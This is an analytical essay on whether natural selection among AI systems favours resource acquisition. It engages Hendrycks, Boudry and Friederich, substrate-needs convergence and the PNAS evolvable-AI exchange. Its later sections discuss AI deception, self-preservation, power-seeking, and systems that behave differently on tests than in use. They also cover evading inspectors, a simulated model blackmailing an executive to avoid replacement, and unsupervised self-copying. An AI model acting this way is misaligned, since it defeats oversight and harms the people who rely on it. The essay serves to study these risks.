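The equation is this general because it is an identity, meaning that it follows from the definitions of its terms and is true whatever happens. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation likewise tells biologists what selection is. Gardner and the critics agree that it can't predict which traits will spread, so researchers still have to find out whether systems that hold more resources leave more copies.

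### What changes the result

Suppose that each period operators shut down a number of reinvesting agents equal to 5 per cent of those present at its start. Their growth falls from 10 per cent to 5, the same as for the ordinary agents, so their share stays at 1 per cent, although their number still rises with the market. If operators remove 6 per cent instead, the share halves about every 72 periods.

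Shutting down both types at the same rate doesn't stop the reinvesting agents from spreading. If operators remove 5 per cent of each type every period, the reinvesting agents still grow by 5 per cent per period, while the number of ordinary agents stays the same. The reinvesting agents make up half the population after about 94 periods, slightly sooner than if operators had done nothing.

With unlimited computing power, as assumed so far, the ordinary agents would increase from 990 to about 124,000 over the first 99 periods, even as their share fell by half. If the supply is instead fixed at 1,020 units, which is what the original thousand agents draw, there are too many agents at the end of each period, and operators close the same proportion of each type until the rest fit. The ordinary agents' share falls as before, but their number now falls too. After 99 periods about 255 of them remain,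 alongside 255 reinvesting agents. After 198 there are about three, alongside 339. Total use stays at 1,020 units, while the average draw per agent rises from 1.02 to 2.98.

The population has shrunk by about two-thirds, so it would be odd to call this change progress. Baez shows that selection is guaranteed to raise average fitness only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant, although the geneticist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 is often read as a general guarantee. Baez's more general result is that differences in fitness produce change, whether or not average fitness improves.

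The outcome under scarcity also depends on which agents operators close. If they closed the heaviest users first, all 11 reinvesting agents would be gone in the first round.

A type's fitness may also depend on how common it and its rivals are, and the replicator equation allows for this. If reinvesting agents bid against each other for the same processors, their growth rate might fall by 1 percentage point for every 10 points of share they gain. At a share of half, they would grow by 5 per cent, no faster than the ordinary agents, and their share would stop rising. Luck also matters, particularly at the beginning, because the figures above are averages and ten agents can easily lose their customers in the same bad month.

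### When do resources raise fitness?

The selection argument rests on the condition that holding resources raises fitness and that the tendency to hold them is heritable.

Evidence that a trait is under selection does not show that it is inherited, so heredity needs separate evidence. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews four decades of field studies inspired by a 1983 paper in which the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold insisted that selection and inheritance are distinct processes. For a single trait, breeders combine the two in the equation R = h²S. R is the change in the trait's average in the next generation, h² is the heritability (the fraction of the trait's variation that is due to genes with additive effects), and S is the difference between the selected parents' average and the whole population's.

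By analogy, suppose the agents that owners choose to copy use 0.5 more units of a resource than the average agent. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation will use 0.2 units more than the last, on average. If the chosen agents used more only because their owners had spare machines, heritability is zero and the next generation will use no more than the last, however strongly owners select.

The link between resources and fitness can fail too. Suppose a translation agency pays the computing bill, decides which agents to copy, and prefers the cheapest one that does acceptable work. The growth rates might then be reversed, at 10 per cent for ordinary agents and 5 per cent for those that draw 3 units. The heavy users' share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.955 per cent in one period. Even if they started at 99 per cent of the population, they would fall to 1 per cent after about 198 periods.

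Resources can also sit idle. In *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen proposes that natural selection maximises "expansive energy", the energy that goes into growth and reproduction. In this sense, an agent gains nothing from a large bank balance it never spends, unless the balance makes people less likely to shut it down. Even useful resources have diminishing returns. If a third processor does not improve a translation, agents with three will not attract more customers than agents with two.

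The condition is therefore most plausible where agents cover their own costs, because the same earnings then pay for both computing power and copies. It is much less plausible where the person who chooses which agents to copy also pays for the resources they use.

### Traits that rise together

A resource can accumulate even if it contributes nothing to fitness, because selection for one trait also changes traits correlated with it. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a CSHL Press supplement to an evolution textbook, gives the example of animals whose size helps them survive but whose tail length has no effect on survival. If larger animals tend to have longer tails, the survivors will have longer tails on average than the original population.

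Something similar probably happened to the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. In the drought of 1977, the birds ate the small seeds first and then had to crack the large ones, and most of the birds died. The survivors were larger in every trait that researchers measured. The researchers found that selection had favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks, but found no evidence that it had acted on beak length, which may have increased only because it is correlated with the other traits.

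Lande and Arnold's contribution was a way to separate the two effects. They related fitness to all the traits at once, which gives each trait a selection gradient, β: its effect on fitness with the other measured traits held constant. Holsinger (2001), in *Selection on multiple characters*, sets out the formula for the total change in trait i within a generation:

sᵢ = β₁Pᵢ₁ + β₂Pᵢ₂ + …

Pᵢⱼ is the covariance between traits i and j, so each trait contributes according to how strongly selection acts on it and how strongly it covaries with trait i.

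The two effects can oppose each other. Arnold collected 94 stink bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. Other things being equal, a bug with a larger thorax was more likely to survive, with a gradient of +0.58 in standardised units. Yet the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs as a whole. Selection strongly favoured small wings (−0.74), and wing and thorax size had a correlation of 0.71, so the wings contributed about −0.53 to the change in the thorax. Two other traits contributed a further −0.12, which made the total negative.

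Selecting for accuracy can increase agents' use of computing power even if their owners don't care how much they use. If owners copy the most accurate agents with a selection gradient of 0.2, and accuracy and computing use have a correlation of 0.6, the copied agents will use 0.12 standard deviations more computing than average. To prevent this, owners would have to penalise computing use directly, with a gradient of −0.12 or stronger. A smaller penalty would only slow the rise. Correlation can also cause attempts to save resources to reduce accuracy. When Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged AI agents for the text they generated, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, selection made the agents both terser and less accurate.

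Selection on one trait can indirectly change another in the next generation only if copies inherit the two together. Accuracy and computing use might go together only because careful firms both check their agents' work and buy large machines. Copying an agent's system prompt would pass on neither habit. When traits are inherited together, the indirect effect can be large. Holsinger describes Arnold's study of garter snakes in California, which attributed 49 per cent of the difference in tail vertebrae between coastal and inland populations to selection on body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that selection caused the difference and that the genetic correlations stayed constant, and neither is certain.

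A more general weakness of such analyses is that an unmeasured trait may be responsible for the effect. A correlation also doesn't necessarily determine where a population ends up. According to Svensson, it can send a population towards its best combination of traits by a slower, curved path. Similarly, computing use might rise while accuracy improves, then fall as owners find agents that are both accurate and cheap.

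### Lotka's argument from energy

In 1922 the biophysicist Lotka argued, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, that selection favours the capture of energy in general. He began with the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's observation that organisms compete above all for energy they can use. Lotka reasoned that the advantage must go to the organisms best at capturing this energy and directing it towards the survival of their species. At first they only take energy that others would have had. But if some sources are unused, selection will also favour any organism that can tap them, and the total flow of energy through living things will increase. Lotka concluded that selection tends to maximise this flow "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject".

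The flow can grow even when the amount of living matter does not. Lotka imagined farmers making crops grow twice as fast and harvesting twice a year instead of once. The land would feed twice as many people, although the average crop standing in the fields would be no larger.

Lotka saw several limits to the principle. Selection can act only on types that arise, so it leads evolution towards greater energy capture only if energy-capturing types eventually appear, which he thought probable. The most economical organism has the advantage when the supply of energy is limited. When unused sources remain, economy still helps, but between two equally economical species, the one better at finding new sources should win. Lotka also admitted that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a considerable gap, because almost any observed flow is a maximum under some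 set of constraints. In an addendum, he discussed J. Johnstone's opposing view that selection among animals weeds out wasteful activity and so conserves energy. Lotka replied that animals had presumably increased the total use of energy when they first appeared in a world of plants.

Later writers disagree about how much Lotka established. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say*, defends his reasoning but stresses that it concerned available energy, not energy as such, and that it fits modern principles about entropy only under rather stringent extra conditions. Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". This seems too strong. Physics implies that an organism needs energy to live, but not that capturing more energy will lead it to leave more descendants, because it may waste the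 surplus or die getting it. The selection argument depends on the same link between capturing more and leaving more descendants, which needs evidence in each case.

Lotka's distinction between limited and expandable supplies is still useful. While people keep building data centres, systems that attract new computing power may do better than systems that only use what they have efficiently. If construction stopped, efficiency would matter more. The comparison with organisms is loose, however, because a plant captures its own sunlight, whereas people usually decide how much computing power an AI system gets.

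### The traits Hendrycks expects selection to favour

Dan Hendrycks, whose 2023 paper revived the selection argument, listed traits that might raise an AI system's fitness. He presented the list as speculation about convergent evolution, the process by which eyes arose independently in different branches of life.

Selection favours useful systems because people adopt products that serve them. When users can't tell the difference, it also favours systems that only appear useful. Hendrycks gives the example of training that rewards answers people believe to be true. Where those people are wrong, the training favours a system that tells them what they expect to hear.

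Selection can favour self-preservation because a system that people switch off stops spreading. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one so integrated into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Over time, more of the second kind will remain. The system doesn't have to plan this, since it may be integrated only because an engineer connected it to the payroll. But Hendrycks also mentions a system that argues that an easy off-switch would make it less reliable. If it argued this in order to stay on, self-preservation would be one of its goals.

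He includes power-seeking, and with it the acquisition of resources, because, he argues, an agent with more influence and resources will be better at achieving what its creator wants, so people will adopt it more widely. It might also influence or coerce its users into keeping it. He also includes accuracy, efficiency, simplicity, deception and the ability to copy itself onto other computers. He thinks weak constraints help too, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told not to break it, and more.

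Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning only that it spreads the system's own information at others' expense. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense, though it intends nothing. This parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

Some items on Hendrycks's list have stronger support than others. It is hard to see how being easy to remove could help a system survive, unless buyers value it, as cautious ones might. The argument that selection favours resource acquisition needs more assumptions: the extra resources must improve the work, whoever decides what to copy must be able to see the improvement, and it must be worth more to that person than the resources cost. Efficiency, which is also on the list, favours using fewer resources. Hendrycks reasonably cites the Price equation to support applying Darwinian reasoning outside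 biology, but the equation is a mathematical identity, so it doesn't determine whether an agent that uses three processors for a job will leave more copies than an agent that uses one.

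## How do the two arguments differ in what they assume and predict?

The single-agent argument and the selection argument both predict that AI systems will gather resources, but their premises differ so much that evidence for one argument may have no bearing on the other.

| | Single-agent argument | Selection argument |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A goal, and reasoning or training that makes the system act on whatever serves it | Systems that differ, copies that resemble their originals, and unequal rates of copying |
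| Number of systems | One is enough | Many, or one system whose parts multiply separately |
| Time | As long as it takes to form and carry out a plan | Repeated rounds of copying |
| Intelligence | Enough to act on the usefulness of resources | None |
| What the resources are for | The agent's final goal | Nothing, though they must have led to more copies |
| When acquisition stops | When more would not serve the goal | When more would not raise the rate of copying |

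How long selection takes depends on how quickly systems multiply. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that several generations of AI systems might fit into a few minutes. By a standard estimate from population genetics, a new variant with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 768 generations to take over a population of 100,000, if it doesn't die out by chance first. That is about 19,000 years for a species that breeds every 25 years, and 32 days for software that people copy every hour. But copying systems before their success can be observed doesn't speed up selection. If a cash reserve only helps an agent at the end of a quarter, then until the quarter ends, hourly copying won't favour agents that keep one.

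The selection argument also assumes less about the systems themselves. Thorstad notes that arguments for instrumental convergence often treat AI agents as optimising for goals, roughly as an ideal maximiser would, and that real agents may not fit this description. Selection works even on systems that don't fit it at all. For this reason, according to Quillette, the PNAS paper on evolvable AI warns that such AI might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.

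The two arguments make different predictions about sacrifice. Suppose a chess robot whose only goal is to win its next match can do so by spending all its money and burning out its processors. On the planning argument, a robot that plans well would do it. On the selection argument, robots that did this would keep disappearing from the population, and those that held something back would become more common.

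The two arguments also apply best in different worlds. Selection between systems needs competitors, so it is most relevant in a world with many powerful parties, where Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little.

### From useful to common, and from common to dangerous

Thorstad's main objection was that an agent may decline to pursue something useful because it also cares about other things. This objection doesn't apply to the selection argument, because a heritable habit that leads to more copies spreads whether or not any agent pursues anything.

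Selection may also reduce scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. If owners copy AI agents according to profit and can't see how the agents earned it, agents with scruples that reduce profit will be copied less. After many rounds, the remaining agents may have fewer scruples than the original ones, even if no individual agent's scruples ever changed.

Even if resource-gathering systems become more common, they may not gather enough to endanger people. Suppose the number of agents of a given type grows each period by 6√r − r per cent, where r is the computing power each agent uses. The first term represents the benefit of better work, which has diminishing returns, and the second represents the cost of computing power. Agents with 1 unit grow in number by 5 per cent, those with 9 units by 9 per cent, and those with 16 units by 8 per cent. Selection therefore pushes the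 population towards 9 units and holds it there. If the price of computing power halves, the best amount rises to 36 units. If agents can get computing power without paying, the second term disappears and each extra unit always adds a little growth, so there is no best amount.

We can't tell from the selection argument alone whether acquisition will level off at a trivial amount or an enormous one. That depends on the disadvantages of acquiring more, who bears them, and whether more acquisitive variants keep appearing.

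### Substrate-needs convergence

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry's argument would close this gap completely. Ellen contrasts instrumental convergence, which comes from optimisation inside a system, with "substrate-needs convergence", which comes from selection outside it. A substrate is the physical material a system is made of. Parts of a machine that happen to create the conditions for their own upkeep and replacement will last and multiply, whatever goals the machine has. *Substrate Needs Convergence* (WillPetillo, 2024) concludes from this argument that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, and that the only protection is therefore not to build artificial general intelligence.

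WillPetillo's summary of the argument, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, concerns a superintelligence that can maintain itself and shape world events. It treats the superintelligence as a population of components, so selection could act among them even if the superintelligence had no rivals. WillPetillo aims to show only that the argument is plausible, although some of its proponents consider it proven.

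The reasoning starts from the claim that no system can sense, model and act on everything around it, and that machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects it didn't foresee. Critics mostly accept this, but not that the errors must build up. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one commenter observed that people run some complex systems with very low failure rates, using backups to cancel small errors. A defender replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes should have made the company more careful. This example shows that careful organisations miss things, but not that what they miss must accumulate until they lose control altogether.

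Some of a system's newly learned or newly built components will turn out to be more growth-oriented than the system intended, much as a cell can become cancerous. Critics answer that error correction can suppress the variation that selection needs. For example, if a machine stores three copies of each bit, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote will be wrong about three times in a trillion. This answer is good for stored data but weaker for a system that learns, as Ellen points out, because a learning system changes its own code on purpose and has no master copy that shows whether a newly learned habit is an error.

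Selection then favours the growth-oriented components. The summary describes this as uncontroversial and adds that an absolute focus on growth beats a partial one. This second claim is too strong, because a tumour that grows without limit kills the body it lives in, and growth has drawbacks, as in the example of computing power above.

Defenders and critics agree that the argument depends on its next claim, that preserving the superintelligence's values would take more control than any system could have. WillPetillo gives an intuition for this claim but not the proof. In an ideal gas, the random movements of the atoms average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast of their motion grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, no forecast will stay accurate enough for the control required. When a commenter asked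 for a link to the proof, a defender asked whether readers would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language, and appealed for patience.

The intuition is mistaken because a system can be controlled without long-range forecasts. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path under the pull of the Sun and the Earth, a three-body problem, but its operators keep it there with a small correction every few weeks and don't need to predict its position years ahead. Inspectors also don't have to remove every harmful variant to keep such variants rare. Suppose one component in a million becomes growth-oriented each round, such components multiply 5 per cent faster than the rest, and inspectors remove 10 per cent of them each round. They settle at about 18 in a million. If inspectors remove only 4 per cent, the components spread, doubling about every 87 rounds.

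Ellen's best reply is that inspection is itself a form of selection, because it removes the variants that inspectors can detect and leaves the others to multiply. Boudry makes the same observation about pests and bacteria in the Quillette essay, and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. In the example, a variant that cut its chance of removal from 10 per cent to 4 per cent would escape control. It is an empirical question whether such variants would keep arising faster than inspectors improved, and the argument holds only if they would do so against every possible inspector.

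If control fails, whatever best serves the components' own upkeep gradually replaces the original goals. It is unclear how long this would take. One commenter suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, or on a superintelligence too incompetent to watch for the problem. WillPetillo answered that it assumes neither, because control is impossible however much effort the system devotes to it. Landry puts the time to human extinction at less than 500 years, though Ellen admits being unable to calculate the rates. Another commenter reasoned that if people can foresee this drift, so can a superintelligence that cares about them, and it could shut itself down before the drift began. A defender of the argument objected that the superintelligence might have other goals that gave it reason to keep running.

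The last steps concern physical needs. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and WillPetillo infers that machines and biological life are fundamentally incompatible. He also assumes that machines would outcompete living things, and concludes that their expansion would eventually destroy all biological life. But people live near chip factories without harm, so the danger comes from how far the machines expand and not from the process alone. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes a precedent in which cyanobacteria released oxygen through photosynthesis and unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. Yet organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts, so the precedent supports vast unintended harm better than total extinction.

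Machines might also choose to leave room for living things. A critic of Ellen offered the example of India, where most Hindus have long refused to treat cattle as meat, although they could have gained by it. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cattle and people need nearly the same environment, that some Indians do slaughter cattle, and that machines would have to show restraint almost without exception. The point about age has some force, because 4,000 years is about 160 human generations, and software that multiplied every minute would reach that number in under three hours. Even so, the example shows that a population can forgo a material benefit for a long time, which counts against a claim that such restraint is impossible.

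Substrate-needs convergence is a good reason to ask whether a system that is safe when first switched on will still be safe after many rounds of repair and learning. It doesn't establish that extinction is unavoidable, because that conclusion depends on a claim about control for which nobody has published a proof.

### Which mechanism has the better evidence?

Boudry thinks writers on AI risk have concentrated on the wrong argument. In the Quillette essay, he writes that natural selection is "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", whereas instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related. In an essay for Human Progress, he argues that a chess program's "goal" of winning lasts only for the game, and that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. He thinks people expect otherwise because,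 until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew was a product of natural selection.

When people save money for a distant purpose, their behaviour fits both mechanisms, so we can't learn from human history what a planner that had never undergone selection would do. Boudry's contrast gives the selection argument only limited support. Biology shows that selection can produce selfishness, but selection has also produced docile sheep, and Boudry expects selfishness only from unsupervised selection. An agent working through a long project has more reason than a chess engine to protect its supply of computing power, so the comparison with chess may not apply.

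The opposite view is that foresight will matter before selection does. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long regarded evolution as slow and wasteful compared with design by an intelligent agent. A planner can use a new idea the same day, while selection has to wait for a suitable variant to appear and multiply. Fast copying shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it. Ellen replies that selection's breadth compensates for its slowness, because it acts on every effect that helps a component persist, including effects that no planner is monitoring.

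### Telling the mechanisms apart

An experimenter can exclude one mechanism by design. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the agents never learned how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't work out what would be profitable. In a comparison version, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random to measure how much the agents changed without selection. In a market that rewarded accuracy, the agents' average output rose from 312 to 443 tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates). Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't attribute this heavier use of computing to selection, because output also rose from 310 to 383 tokens with random copying and the two final figures were too close.

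The entire final population descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs where the market charged for tokens, and in none of the runs with random copying.

Outside the laboratory, records of individual systems would be the best way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose average computing use rises from 2 units to 3 over a year. If the same systems used a little more every month, the rise came from reasoning or learning. If each system's use stayed the same, but owners replaced light users with copies of heavy ones, the rise came from selection. Owners could also pause all copying, which would halt a rise due to selection but not one due to planning.

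The two arguments also predict different responses to a new opportunity. If a cheap source of computing power appears that no earlier agent has used, a capable planner should start using it as soon as it notices the benefit. Agents whose habits come from selection should ignore it until a variant happens to use it and multiplies.

Imitation is a third possible explanation. In one simulation, the language model Claude played an email agent that a fictional company planned to replace, and it blackmailed the executive responsible. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry interprets this as role-play, since the scenario was full of hints pointing to blackmail. Experimenters could test his interpretation by varying the story and the incentives separately, to see whether the behaviour changes with the story, as role-play should, or with the incentives, as planning should. As Boudry acknowledges, role-played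 deception is still a reason not to give an agent free access to a bank account.

### How they could reinforce each other

These tests work best when only one mechanism is present, but in practice each may strengthen the other. Hendrycks (2024) combines them in a lecture slide that calls self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation", using the language of goals to describe what helps a system spread. If planning for resources leads to more copies, selection will favour systems that plan for them. Thorstad found no reason in the single-agent argument to expect agents whose other values don't hold them back from seeking resources, and selection would then provide one.

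Planning can strengthen selection in turn. An agent can think of a new way to earn money that random changes to its instructions might not have produced for thousands of rounds, and other firms can copy the method the next day. Hendrycks also describes a loop in which selfish systems persuade people to give up some control, natural selection then has more influence over the next round, and it favours even more selfish systems.

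Foresight could also counteract selection. An agent that wanted its goal to last and understood how its copies' goals could drift might inspect the copies and delete any that had begun gathering resources for other ends.

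## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

The selection argument applies to real AI systems only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions: the systems must differ, later systems must resemble the ones they came from, and some must multiply faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Boudry and Friederich, his main critics, accept this but object that the conditions are too easy to meet, and that a population can meet them without becoming selfish or driven to acquire resources.

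### Hendrycks's case

Variation requires many systems. Hendrycks thinks it highly improbable that one laboratory will discover how to build human-level AI, sell it to everyone at a reasonable price, and so shape nearly all the advanced AI in the world. Many systems can work in parallel, a varied group tends to make better decisions than a single member, and an army wants different things from its agents than an advertising firm does. Some customers will also set weaker limits than others.

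Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" because he thinks it doesn't need literal reproduction. A developer may adjust an earlier version, or train a new model from scratch but reuse the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. Agents may also imitate each other. To him, any similarity between one generation and the next counts as retention. That is enough for Lewontin's condition, but the selection argument works only if the particular trait persists. A new model could share its predecessor's architecture and nearly all its data, yet use far less computing power because its developers trained it to give shorter answers.

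Copying can also be too exact for natural selection, which needs new variants. In cells, these come from DNA copying errors, which occur up to once every ten billion base pairs even after proofreading. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks leaves unclear whether new variants in AI come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and whether the changes are small or sweeping. They observe that most computer viruses are a poor example of Darwinian evolution because they multiply at different rates but never vary.

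Differential fitness is the easiest condition to establish, since people copy some products more than others. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product. He also argues that the designs that spread have become harder to inspect. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which made it more versatile but its decisions harder to understand, and the field adopted its approach. This history is decent evidence that ability can spread at the expense of transparency, but it is not direct evidence about whether acquisitive systems spread.

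Hendrycks argues that meeting the conditions for natural selection makes AI risk "a question of degree" rather than speculation. Web browsers also meet these conditions, but decades of competition have not given any browser a drive for self-preservation. We need to know what kind of selection is acting on AI systems, as well as how much.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich take their answer from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design lead to small changes in fitness. Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of natural selection, while others are marginal. Empires, for example, are a marginal case because they grow at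 different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

AI development is some way from the paradigm on this map. Most animals and plants inherit their traits from one or two parents, so their family lines branch and stay apart. AI developers constantly borrow from each other's work, and *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution mostly changes designs in small steps.

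The point about borrowing is weaker than it looks, because bacteria borrow too, by taking up genes from one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that this is how they can become resistant to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation. Suppose one vendor's agents start keeping spare servers running in case of a rush, and every rival copies the method within a month. No vendor gains market share, so selection among vendors has had no effect, but the method has spread to every agent. An observer who tracked only the vendors would miss this.

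Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. It can affect both which new variants arise and which are selected. Kenneth Harris (2026) models the effect on new variants in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He writes that DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible, but AI systems that design their own descendants will do so with a strong direction. Such direction makes evolution less Darwinian but doesn't make it safer, because a designer who understands what makes agents profitable can reach an acquisitive design much sooner than random changes would.

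Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who does the choosing. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that AI systems undergo selection by using Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers a farmer choosing which cows to breed. But he supports his claim that selection produces selfishness with cases in which nobody chooses, such as male lions killing cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks considers the difference between natural and artificial selection unimportant in theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions for selection hold, but say it makes "all the difference" to which traits spread.

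Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and people often kill a dog that attacks them or prevent it from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the outcome was the opposite of selfishness. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears to manipulate people into copying them. Boudry and Friederich accept this description but find it pointless, since the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. If a "selfish" AI system is only one that spreads its own information, then a spaniel is selfish too, and being selfish in this sense is no reason for alarm.

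A population is domesticated, in the sense used here, when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, since developers created GPT-5 rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

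This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will evolve selfish drives, but a much weaker one to the claim that they will come to hold more resources. The bookkeeping agents that small firms copy because they are profitable are fully domesticated, since an owner approves every copy, yet their cash balances and computing use can rise. Darwin called this "unconscious selection", in which people keep the individuals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention it in passing, but it deserves more attention here because it allows resources to accumulate even when people fully control the copying.

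### Hidden traits and feral systems

An AI system might understand how people were selecting it and hide whatever they disliked. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so using this deception to explain selfishness is circular. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument would require many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever managing to push back.

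Hiding need not be deliberate, although the charge of circularity assumes it is. Suppose developers delete every version that takes extra computing power during tests. A version that takes it only on jobs longer than the tests will survive, even if it can't detect that it is being tested. A moth with eye-like spots on its wings likewise deceives birds without intending to. Developers can lengthen their tests, but whether they will do so in time is an empirical question.

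Domestication would end if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied, they could start to compete for computing time and money in the way Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it would be dangerous, but they think selection might still not be blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. People benefited from selecting dogs with foresight because they did the planning and followed their own preferences, so planning by AI systems offers little comfort.

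They also doubt that market competition amounts to blind selection, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies that companies developed in competitive markets.

### How breeding could go wrong

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and blind selection, which they call the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They write in the abstract of their PNAS paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in this closed environment without anyone choosing which code should survive.

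Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how much reassurance animal breeding offers. They argue that selecting for one trait can also change traits correlated with it. Farmers bred cows for milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because they have more of that ability. Thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable, but the researchers expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better able to deceive people and escape.

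Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs are as easy to control as ever, though they now play far better than any grandmaster. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But selecting chess programs for strength improves them only at chess, while selecting agents for writing software and running long projects also improves skills that would help them get around restrictions. Even if Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't create a desire to dominate, Müller and his co-authors may be right that greater ability makes mistakes in selection harder to correct.

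The PNAS paper's next objection is that nobody controls the breeding. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and pass it on, and hobbyists, companies and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry quotes the paper's remark that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." He answers that husbandry was always like this, since thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crop varieties of their time without a central programme. He adds that breeders with different aims should pull AI systems in different directions, as they did with dogs, and that this makes one selfish type less likely to take over.

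Diverse breeders make a single personality less likely, but their different aims can still favour the same trait. One firm may select agents for sales, another for legal research and a third for trading, and all three may end up with agents that use more computing power, because it improves all three kinds of work. Dog breeders had no such shared reason to produce one kind of dog. Bostrom's claim that different goals call for the same means applies to the goals of breeders as well as to those of agents.

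The PNAS paper also points out that selection continues after a developer releases a system. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters. Boudry accepts this and compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He blames the harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters for assigning responsibility but not for predicting how much computing power the resulting systems will use, since a population of systems that serves thousands of greedy owners may use as much as one that serves itself.

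Boudry's best evidence is that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in later releases. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. To the extent that this is right, deception lowers a model's fitness if somebody notices it.

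### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for PNAS that called Müller and colleagues' view of how close the danger is "overstated". In their reply of 2 July, Müller and colleagues argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", biologists' term for an organism's observable features, which limits how well people can test for rare catastrophic failures.

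Selection can't remove a fault that the selectors never see, and copying the version also copies the fault. A version that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. If customers then use it for a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He concedes that the method is "not without risk". The precedent is reassuring about typical behaviour, because breeders did get docile dogs. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because a dog that attacks its owner harms only the people nearby, while a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy.

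Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without being explicitly told to, although evolution did not produce this ability. They see self-copying as a possible route from breeding to an ecosystem. Deception could be another, because a system with leverage over people might gain new abilities, including replication with heritable variation.

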